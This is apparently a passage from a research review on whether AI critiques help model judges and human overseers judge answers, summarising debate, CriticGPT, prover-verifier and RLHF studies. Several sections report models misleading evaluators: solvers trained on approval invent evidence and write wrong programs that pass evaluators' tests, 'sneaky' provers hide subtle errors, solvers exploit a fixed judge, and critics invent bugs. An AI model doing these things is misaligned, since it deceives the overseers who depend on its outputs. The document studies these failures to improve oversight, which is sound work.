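The commenter also objected that macro-F1 can favor a judge that rejects more often, even at random. Elasky and colleagues replied that, by their calculation, this would explain about 1 point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. The gains in accuracy were smaller but still significant in the same five pairings: about 11 points on logic for both pairs, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics.

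Most of the critique's benefit over the solver's defense came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair on code, wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 16.0% of all answers to 8.7%, while right answers that it rejected stayed at about 3.5%. A critique can also help by approving an answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answers, it rejected many correct ones that it couldn't have produced itself. One critique reduced these mistakes from 21.0% of all its decisions to 0.8%.

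### The critic has to know more than its reader

The researchers found that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as something to check. The error counts from the code and logic tests show how much the critic's accuracy matters.

| Critic / judge | Judge's accuracy, answer only | Critic's accuracy | Judge's accuracy after one critique |
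|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 75.8% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 78.3% | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 83.3% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge. In the other two, it was either barely more accurate or less accurate. Every critic, including the two that didn't help, was better at checking answers than at producing them. That doesn't make a model a useful critic unless it is also better at checking than its reader.

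The researchers also gave the larger Qwen pair's debates on code to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself. Macro-F1 with the answer alone rose from 66.1 to 80.1, but with one critique it stayed almost the same, at 84.7. The benefit of the critique shrank from 18.5 points to 4.6 because the stronger judge already had most of the information the critic could provide.

Part of the original benefit also came from a prompt that told the judge to be skeptical of the solver and to verify everything independently, which made the smaller judge reject too many correct programs. A simpler prompt raised that judge's score to 74.6 when it saw only the answer, which cut the benefit of a critique to about 10 points.

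In the first three rows of the table, a judge that copied the critic's verdict without reading anything else would have done about as well as the real judges. Better accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge checked the critique. Copying a good critic works for an overseer only until the critic becomes unreliable or learns to bluff.

### Checking a claim and accepting testimony

A reader can treat a critique as testimony and weigh the critic's word, as a patient might weigh a doctor's opinion. The reader can also treat it as a claim and run a test whose result depends on whether the claim is true, such as running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it. Testimony is only as reliable as the critic, but a claim that passes a sound check is useful even if nobody trusts the critic.

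Elasky and colleagues describe a successful check on a problem called "Construct a tree". Given two numbers, *n* and *s*, the program must build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. The solver's program ruled out totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the top one.

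With only the answer, the judge retraced the examples from the problem and one trivial case, wrote a table of checks, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum, and the judge rederived it and tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. For that input, the program builds a tree with subtree sizes of 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, and reports success when it should report that no tree exists. The judge rejected the program.

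In the other example, about blocking points on a grid, the program contained these lines:

```python
m = 1
while m < n:
    m <<= 1
print(4 * m)
```

When *n* is 0, the correct answer is 1, but the program prints 4 because the loop never runs. The critic named this case and gave the correct answer, though it wrongly said that the program prints 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote its own table, in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for *n* = 0 that doesn't exist. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

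Tracing four short lines would have exposed both the judge's mistake and the critic's smaller one, and the verdict would still have been "wrong". The judge's table looked like a check, but its contents didn't depend on what the program does.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and mark whether the judge had verified anything itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 97% to 100% of cases after one critique. In the failing pairings, the rate fell from 67% with the answer alone to 16% with a critique for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. No person confirmed the labels, but moderate labeling errors wouldn't explain drops this large.

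Both conditions held in three of these pairings and neither held in two, so the tests can't show what happens when only one holds. A judge that checks carefully might benefit from a critic less accurate than itself, for example if the critic notices different errors.

In the June update, Elasky and colleagues are more pessimistic about how much the judges check. The recall of the larger Qwen critic's judge (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. After finding similar drops for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair, they suspected that judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict. Deference probably explains only part of the drop, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which judges would find harder too. The high rates of checking among successful judges come only from verdicts that turned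 out to be correct.

When a judge does defer to the critic, false objections are dangerous. The untrained critics invented few, on 1% to 2% of puzzles and 3% to 11% of programs. In one case, the critic traced a correct program on an example, skipped the line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program prints −1 instead of 3. The solver pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated its faulty trace. A reader could catch this error only by tracing the program again.

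Telling a judge to be more suspicious doesn't reliably help. The solver and critic both correctly considered one program sound, but the judge followed its instruction to look for a failing input and invented a bug that the preceding line of code rules out. However, gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it produced more badly formatted verdicts.

### One critique or a longer debate

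Almost all the benefit came from the first critique. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, adding replies from both sides left 94% to 99% of the judge's decisions unchanged. Adding a second solver that defended its own answer had no clear effect on the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

A solver's defense gives the judge information, but it pushes the judge toward accepting the answer. On the logic puzzles, judges given a defense rejected far fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. A critic gives the judge a reason to examine things the solver didn't point out.

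Replies mattered more in the debate-training experiments, where a solver's rebuttal helped a weakened judge resist invented quotations. This difference makes sense if rebuttals mainly help by answering false accusations, since these untrained critics made few. An overseer with an honest critic could save time by reading a single critique, but an overseer whose critic was trained to win would have more reason to read the solver's reply.

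### Selecting answers as a stand-in for training

Because Arcadia Alignment selected answers instead of training a solver, it could vary how strongly the judge's opinion shaped the result. The solver draws *n* answers at random from a question's pool of 50, with repeats allowed, and submits the one that the judge likes best. In a pool of *N* answers, the one that ranks *r*-th from the bottom wins with probability

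$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no drawn answer ranks higher than this one, and the second subtracts the chance that they all rank lower. The judge's top-ranked answer comes up 2% of the time if the solver draws one answer and 33% if it draws 20. If that answer is wrong, drawing more answers makes the solver worse.

When only the judge's opinion counted, selection made the solver's answers on programming questions and formal proofs more convincing but less accurate. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting answers by a weak judge's opinion can sometimes improve them.

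On the programs and proofs, an ordinary critic raised accuracy but lowered the judge's approval, presumably because the critiques exposed some of the wrong answers that the judge had ranked highly. On the programs and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the solver a similar amount of extra reasoning, so the benefit wasn't simply due to more text. On the proofs, the extra reasoning worked better. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

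A follow-up analysis examined why selecting the most damaging critiques had added no significant gain. Averaging the judge's scores across several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while using the same number of critiques to find the harshest one helped very little, except on programs when the solver could also reply. An overseer who can get several critiques may therefore do better to weigh them all than to read only the most alarming one.

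*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* also found that an opposing adviser protects a fixed judge. As a lone adviser became more capable, the judge selected correct answers less often, but its accuracy stayed level when there was an opposing adviser. However, debate barely beat averaging the judge's own decisions over randomly masked images. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by limiting reward hacking, which could make a judge more reliable without helping it understand the answer.

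### From a model judge to a person

Elasky and colleagues used a critic and judge from the same model family in all eight pairings, so the two may have had the same blind spots. If both miss the same kind of bug, a critique can't correct the judge, though a person might notice the bug unaided. A judge may also interpret explanations from its own family unusually well, which would make the critiques look more useful than they would be to a person. Elasky and colleagues consider shared blind spots the more likely problem. Arcadia Alignment paired its critics with judges from other developers and still found that a critique generally helped, but it measured the accuracy of the selected answers, not of individual decisions.

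People also have other ways to check. These judges had to trace programs without running them, while a programmer could run the four-line program with *n* = 0 and see the 4 immediately. But people can also rely too much on a critic for reasons that may not apply to a model judge, such as fatigue or deadlines.

The condition about the critic's accuracy should also apply to any reader who mostly defers to the critic, since that reader ends up about as accurate as the critic. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small set of answers with known labels before relying on debate. Developers could run the same tests with human overseers by comparing the overseers' unaided decisions with the critic's and watching whether the overseers try the critic's examples. The tests would work best on tasks that resemble the real ones.

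None of these tests shows what would happen after training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks learned across questions, such as the approving comments that DeepMind's solver learned to add. The small effect of selecting harsh critiques is therefore weak evidence that training a critic to convince a judge would be harmless.

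## Comparisons of model readers and human readers

Researchers can test whether text that helps a model also helps people by choosing text for its effect on a model and then measuring its effect on people, or by scoring the same critiques for both effects. The older studies tested this with solutions and explanations instead of critiques.

### Critiques rewarded for better revisions

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* trained critics by rewarding critiques that led to better revisions, then asked people to assess the critiques. The method is called refinement-oriented critique optimization (RCO). For each critique, the solver writes five revisions, and a separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original answer twice, swapping their order the second time. A revision earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the critique's reward is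 the average of the ten results. The training reward depends only on this model's preferences, even on mathematics and programming tasks.

For comparison, the researchers trained another critic on Qwen's ratings of the critiques themselves, which amounts to an approval reward with a model as the rater.

Three doctoral students then compared critiques of 200 answers, and the revisions that a small solver, Llama-2-7B, wrote after reading those critiques. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the students considered the RCO critic better, equal or worse.

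| RCO critic compared with | Critiques: better / equal / worse | Revisions: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 48 / 35 / 17 | 49 / 24.5 / 26.5 |
| The critic trained on approval | 38 / 32.5 / 29.5 | 47.5 / 25.5 / 27 |
| A larger untrained model, Llama-3-70B | 66 / 18.5 / 15.5 | 43 / 33.5 / 23.5 |

Training on revisions produced critiques that people liked better, but people's opinion of a critique did not reliably predict their opinion of the resulting revision. On question answering, the students preferred the approval-trained critic's critiques by 40% to 32.5%, yet they preferred the revisions that followed the RCO critic's critiques by 47.5% to 37.5%. The approval-trained critic tended to write fuller analyses with vaguer suggestions. Any two students gave the same rating about 61% of the time for critiques, compared with 77% for revisions.

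These ratings don't show that the critiques would help an overseer, because the students never had to decide whether an answer was right. They judged which critique was more accurate, thorough, clear and constructive, with instructions to look especially at the suggestions for improvement, so they were partly rating the critiques as advice for a solver.

In one published example, a person who can eat 200 more calories has a 300-gram bag of chips containing 1,250 calories, and the question is how many grams they can eat. The solver's program used an invented conversion of four grams per calorie and returned 800 grams, more than the whole bag. The RCO critic flagged the conversion and explained how to calculate the right one, and the revised program gave the correct answer of 48 grams. But the critic misstated the program's conversion as four calories per gram. It also flagged the program for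 calculating the "maximum" number of grams, which was supposedly different from what the question asked for. The human evaluators still preferred this critique, mainly for its thoroughness.

The evidence about verdicts is better. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers, the RCO critic's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.6%, although it wasn't trained on that task. The approval-trained critic's accuracy fell to 65.6%. So a revision reward can improve a critic's judgment as a side effect, as it did to a smaller extent in *Critique-RL*.

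### Matching human reasons

*EnGRICH* scores critiques and the resulting revisions separately. Its critics read two answers, critique both and pick the better one. Their training doesn't use revisions. It rewards them for picking the right answer and, if they do, for giving reasons like those a human reviewer would give.

To measure the reasons during training, a second model writes a list of points that a good critique should cover. It learned to do this from human critiques. A third model then checks the critic's text against the list. If the critique covers *m* points correctly, omits *u* and misstates *e*, it scores

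$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one scores 0.67. If it had omitted the misstated point too, it would have scored 0.75. The critic earns 1 + 0.5*q* for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, so a misstatement reduces its reward more than an omission does. This reward comes closer to rewarding true reasons than the five compared earlier, although a false claim about something that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score.

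After training, the researchers measured agreement with human reasons in two ways, using GPT-5.5 to do the scoring:

- Common-correct F1 covers only cases where all seven critics in the comparison chose correctly, so differences in their verdicts can't affect it. GPT-5.5 splits the human feedback into *h* reasons and the critique into *a* claims, then matches them one to one, with partial credit for partial matches. If the matches add up to *M*, the score is 2*M*/(*a* + *h*).
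- Outcome-process inconsistency is the share of a critic's correct choices for which its main arguments overlap too little with the human's.

The critic based on Qwen3-4B had a common-correct F1 of 18.2% and an inconsistency rate of 28.1%. A critique would get the same F1 if it made six claims and only one of them fully matched one of five human reasons. The other five claims could still be true, since a human reviewer may not mention every flaw. But even the best critic in the comparison mostly gave different reasons from the human reviewers.

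For the revision test, two larger models each wrote eight answers to every question. The critic chose two of each model's eight answers and critiqued them, and that model then edited the two into one final answer. The researchers told the model not to solve the question again or change anything the critique hadn't mentioned. They compared the final answer with one the same model had written directly.

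*EnGRICH*'s critic came first on both measures of human reasons and also produced the largest improvements from revision. This is only weak evidence that the revision test measures the same thing as the other two, because it compared just four critics, and two unrelated rankings of four would have the same winner a quarter of the time.

The revision test also gives the critic credit for choosing good answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a critic raises this to 70% by choosing among eight answers to each question. That gain comes before anyone uses the critique. *EnGRICH*'s critic was also the most accurate at choosing between answers, so its advantage could come partly or even mostly from selection. Giving every critic the same two answers would test the critiques more fairly.

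Another comparison shows that two critics can choose equally well but differ in the quality of their reasons. The researchers trained a version of the critic in which the model that writes the list of points stopped learning early. On the same set of human comparisons, this critic chose correctly 77.1% of the time, as did the full version. But its common-correct F1 was only 15.7%, and its inconsistency rate was 33.9%. An overseer who measured only how often the critics chose correctly would have had no reason to prefer either.

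### Solutions that a small model can check

An older experiment found clearer signs that text written for a model reader can also help people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model on grade-school math problems to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check.

The prompt assigned the large model either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. The model earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. If the verifier scored a solution below the average for its group, the reward was −1. If the score was above average, the reward was its distance from the average, positive if the solution was right or wrong as the role required and negative otherwise.

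The researchers repeated this over several rounds. They began each round by training a new verifier on solutions from previous rounds, so it learned from the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers. In the debate-training experiments, by contrast, the judge usually stayed fixed while the critic learned to exploit it.

Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The sneaky solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to containing a single subtle one, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The result for sneaky solutions is less certain because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

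When the model was trained only to get the right answer, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where an overseer would most need to notice mistakes. The helpful solutions stayed as easy to judge as those from before training, but they were correct somewhat less often than solutions from training on answers alone.

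Kirchner and colleagues also tried what is essentially a conviction reward, where the model was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was right. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. This result comes from a flawed pilot, so it doesn't prove that conviction rewards can't help people. Still, the only version with a measured benefit to people also compared each solution with the right answer.

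### A good answer with a useless explanation

A model's success at a task is a poor predictor of whether its explanations help people. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's explanation of its own answer, and then answered again. An explanation counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as not useful if the second answer was wrong. If both answers were right, the effect was unclear.

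The table shows the results for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Useful explanations | Not useful | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |

The most accurate model wrote the least useful explanations. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages matter little now. On individual questions, whether a model answered correctly was also almost unrelated to how useful its explanation was. Joshi and colleagues measured this relationship with Theil's U, which is 0 if knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other and 1 if it fully determines the other. Theil's U was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on a second set of questions.

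Giving the explanation to another model and asking it related questions produced a better predictor. Some questions rephrased the original, some had the opposite answer, and others required similar reasoning. For example, an explanation might state that the Moscow Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85. A reader can then work out that the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland and that it isn't the larger of the two. An explanation scored 1 on a related question if it turned the model's wrong answer into a right one, 0 if the model was right both before and after reading it, and −1 if the model was wrong after reading it. The explanation's overall score was its most common score across the related questions.

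Theil's U between this score and usefulness to people was 0.227, much higher than for accuracy but still low. When the researchers trained T5-Large to write explanations that scored well, the share of explanations that were useful to people rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy fell by about two points. Training on a model reader's understanding therefore made explanations slightly more useful to people.

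Even a measure based on human accuracy can reward false reasons. One question asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American literary and artistic movement. The explanation dated the movement's start to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888, but the movement flourished in the 1920s and Capone was born in 1899. Like critique B of the `gcd` program, the explanation was false but led to the right result, and it counted as useful because it moved readers from no to yes, the correct answer.

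### When the benefit is likely to carry over

A strong solver can make a critic look more useful than it is to other readers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the revised answer over the original in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, with ties counted as half. The critics are Llama-3-8B before and after RCO training.

| Solver | No critique | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
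|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.7 | 72.1 | 82.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.2 | 78.2 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.5 | 79.4 | 89.1 |

The strongest solver had the best revisions, but the trained critic improved them by only 1.6 points, and the untrained critic made them worse. The weakest solver gained 23.9 points from the trained critic. A high score after revision is therefore weak evidence that a person could use the critique. Improvement is stronger evidence when the solver couldn't have fixed the answer alone.

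The reader can also be too weak. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the solver, the solutions were accurate but again hard for people to follow. They suspect that a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. In most revision experiments, the solver is at least about as capable as the critic, which may be the wrong choice for developers who want critiques that people can follow.

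The reader's knowledge matters as well as its skill. In one example from the RCO experiments, a user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish. The approval-trained critic described it as a sour soup with pickled vegetables, and the solver added pickled cabbage and carrots. A person who had never heard of koldskål could easily have made the same mistake. In another example, the critic suggested adding academic citations to an answer about what a steel rocking chair is made of. The solver attributed a claim to an unnamed study in a materials journal, which the paper describes as a hallucination. A human writer would probably have ignored the suggestion or looked for a real source, so a critique can also do more harm to a model than to a person.

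Text that helps a model reader is most likely to help a human reader too when the human can check it without outside knowledge. The contractors who judged mathematics solutions could see every step and were asked to look for mistakes. The crowdworkers who read about Al Capone had to trust dates they might not know. Explanations that failed to help with the original question often misled people on related questions, including some they had previously answered correctly. Many overseers will likewise have to trust a critique if it relies on facts about a large program or a specialist field that they have no time to look up.

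Developers could adapt the related-questions test to critics. After reading critique A of the `gcd` program, a reader should be able to predict that `gcd(21, 35)` never finishes. A reader who believed critique B would predict that it works. Unlike a revision reward, this question can distinguish the two critiques. The reader must depend on the critique, because a model that can trace the program itself would answer correctly after reading either critique.

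## Studies with human evaluators

Studies with people are needed to show how people respond to a critique, because tests with model readers can only suggest it. The early human studies, from 2022 and 2024, used critics that OpenAI researchers had built to help people find flaws. Newer studies measure how well people make decisions with AI help, but that help usually isn't a critique.

### Real and false flaws in summaries

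Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques that people had written, so the training did not reward critiques for their effect on a reader. In the main experiment, people tried to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could add any of them to their own list with a click.

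People with the model's help found flaws in 78% of its summaries, compared with 54% for people without it. Those with help also rated the summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those.

These figures don't show whether people noticed real flaws or accepted false ones. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They therefore asked some people to write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. The writers recorded the flaw and later checked whether reviewers had found it.

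Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. Reviewers wrote more critiques with help, so the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. At those rates, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

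A critic can inform an overseer about a flaw only if it can describe it. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them in two ways.

- **By estimate:** The model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate.
- **By critique:** The model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged how serious the flaw in the critique was. The researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw, and an invalid critique counted as the least serious.

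If choosing answers by the model's estimates of their quality works better than choosing by its critiques, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't convey. Choosing by estimate did produce better summaries, by about the same margin for large and small models. On artificial tasks with known solutions, estimates worked better for a logic puzzle, but critiques worked better for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension.

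The gap doesn't prove that the model has found a flaw and failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries were often poor. It could then guess correctly that a summary was flawed without knowing what the flaw was. An overseer would get a true verdict with no reason, as in critique C of the `gcd` program. The models date from 2022, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models, but researchers could run the same test on them.

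### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used an approval reward to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Contractors rated several critiques of each program, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

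McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in programs to help raters check the critiques. A contractor added a subtle bug to a program, described it as if they had caught it in a review, and made sure that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then rated critiques of that program, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were better.

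In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. It did this by checking whether a file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a similarly named folder could also pass this check. An overseer can confirm the flaw by considering a folder called `/safedir2`.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones, which were mistakes by ChatGPT that a contractor had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for natural bugs and in more than 80% for planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

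CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to identify the real bug but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques of each program, scoring each critique by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each comment, and picking the one with the highest score. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims.

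Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance between catching bugs and avoiding false claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. They began with a form that already contained its comments, and they often deleted some. To reject a false comment, they only had to check one claim about a quoted piece of code, which explains why the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. The teams still made more than people working without a critic, so the contractors failed to catch some of the bugs CriticGPT invented.

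Contractors working with CriticGPT were much more thorough than contractors alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. They deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added their own. This suggests that CriticGPT produced most of the teams' findings and the contractors mainly filtered them.

### Finding flaws and judging correctly

A reviewer can find more flaws without judging more accurately. Every program in CriticGPT's bug tests contained a bug, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have made no mistakes. A real overseer also sees correct answers and may reject some of them because a critic reports flaws that don't exist. In this hypothetical example, 30 of 100 programs contain a bug.

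| Reviewer | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 15 of 30 | 5 of 70 | 80 |
| With a critic | 24 of 30 | 20 of 70 | 74 |

The reviewer catches nine more bugs with the critic but makes fewer correct decisions overall. The critic is worth using here only if missing a bug does at least 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct program.

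McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing decisions in an experiment with mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data. A contractor had already rated each answer "flawless". When CriticGPT found a problem in such an answer, another person reviewed it with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

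The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem. There was also no answer key, so some of the lower ratings could reflect persuasion instead of real flaws. But the reviewers didn't accept every complaint, since in about three quarters of cases they saw no problem that serious.

The researchers ultimately wanted to know whether people assisted by a critic would train better models. Testing this would have been too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They note that this assumption could be wrong, because a critic may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

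### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is trained on approval from people who don't know the truth. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general method also used to train CriticGPT. The models were solvers, but their reward depended on convincing a reader, as a critic's reward can.

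In one task, a solver read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards. One came from a model trained to imitate people's judgments of such arguments. The other came from a model of general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare outputs from different models.

The other task was programming, which had too few human ratings to learn from. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. They therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated better with people's judgments than actual correctness did (0.59 versus 0.49).

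Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, could run their own tests on the programs, and earned more for correct judgments. The last column counts only items that the solver got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
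|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The solvers' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Training with the first reward made evaluators more lenient and also less accurate, to the point that they did worse than chance. Their error rate rose by more than their approval rate, so if correctness stayed the same, they must also have rejected more correct answers, about five more per 100 outputs.

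The solvers learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to argue consistently for false conclusions. On the programming task, they wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Nobody had instructed or deliberately trained them to mislead.

The solvers were small, old models, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The programming reward only imitated human ratings, so the programming result shows what can happen when a check is about as weak as one done by a hurried person.

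A critic trained on approval would face similar pressure. CriticGPT's raters had some protection because they knew about a real bug in most of the programs, but they could still be fooled by a critique's other claims. The prover-verifier game had a stronger safeguard, since its reward for helpful solutions also depended on whether the answer was correct.

### Evidence without a verdict

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's wrong claim when one could have judged better without help. Measuring it requires tasks with known answers and a comparison group that works without the assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance on a fact-checking task by taking the cases where the assistant was wrong and checking whether people did worse with help than without. They also counted how often people were wrong when the assistant was right,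 which they called under-reliance.

The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

The researchers then focused on 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of these, a lower accuracy than people achieved without help. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and the table compares each group with raters who had no help. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference.

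| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, up from 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
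| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did best when the assistant was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Only raters who saw the search results and evidence without a verdict became significantly more accurate overall, reaching 73.3%.

One possible explanation is that raters can copy a verdict but have to draw their own conclusion from evidence. But the evidence may also have been sound in some cases where the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they divided the sentences by the assistant's verdict, not by the quality of its evidence, so the result doesn't prove that people can resist misleading evidence.

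Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, removed the over-reliance but also the benefit. The raters may have ignored both arguments.

The researchers also combined the assistant and the raters, using the assistant's judgment where its confidence was high and the majority vote of several raters for the rest. The combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence. The second figure was better than either the assistant or the raters achieved alone.

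An assistant that helps novices can make the same people less accurate once they have learned the task. In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with confidence made them significantly less accurate than raters without help.

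### Suggested answers on hard questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. In one condition, people saw the two most likely answers according to GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. The researchers tested this on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. The model's own answer was right on 46 of them.

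| | Model right | Model wrong | All 122 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People with two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Change | +17.4 points | +5.3 points | +9.9 points |

The gain when the model was wrong wasn't statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two gains as over-reliance. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

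By Jain and colleagues' measure, however, this isn't over-reliance, because people did no worse with help than without it. The help gave them little protection against the model's mistakes. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so a gain of 5.3 points could also be real. People alone answered only 19.3% of these questions correctly, so they also had little accuracy to lose.

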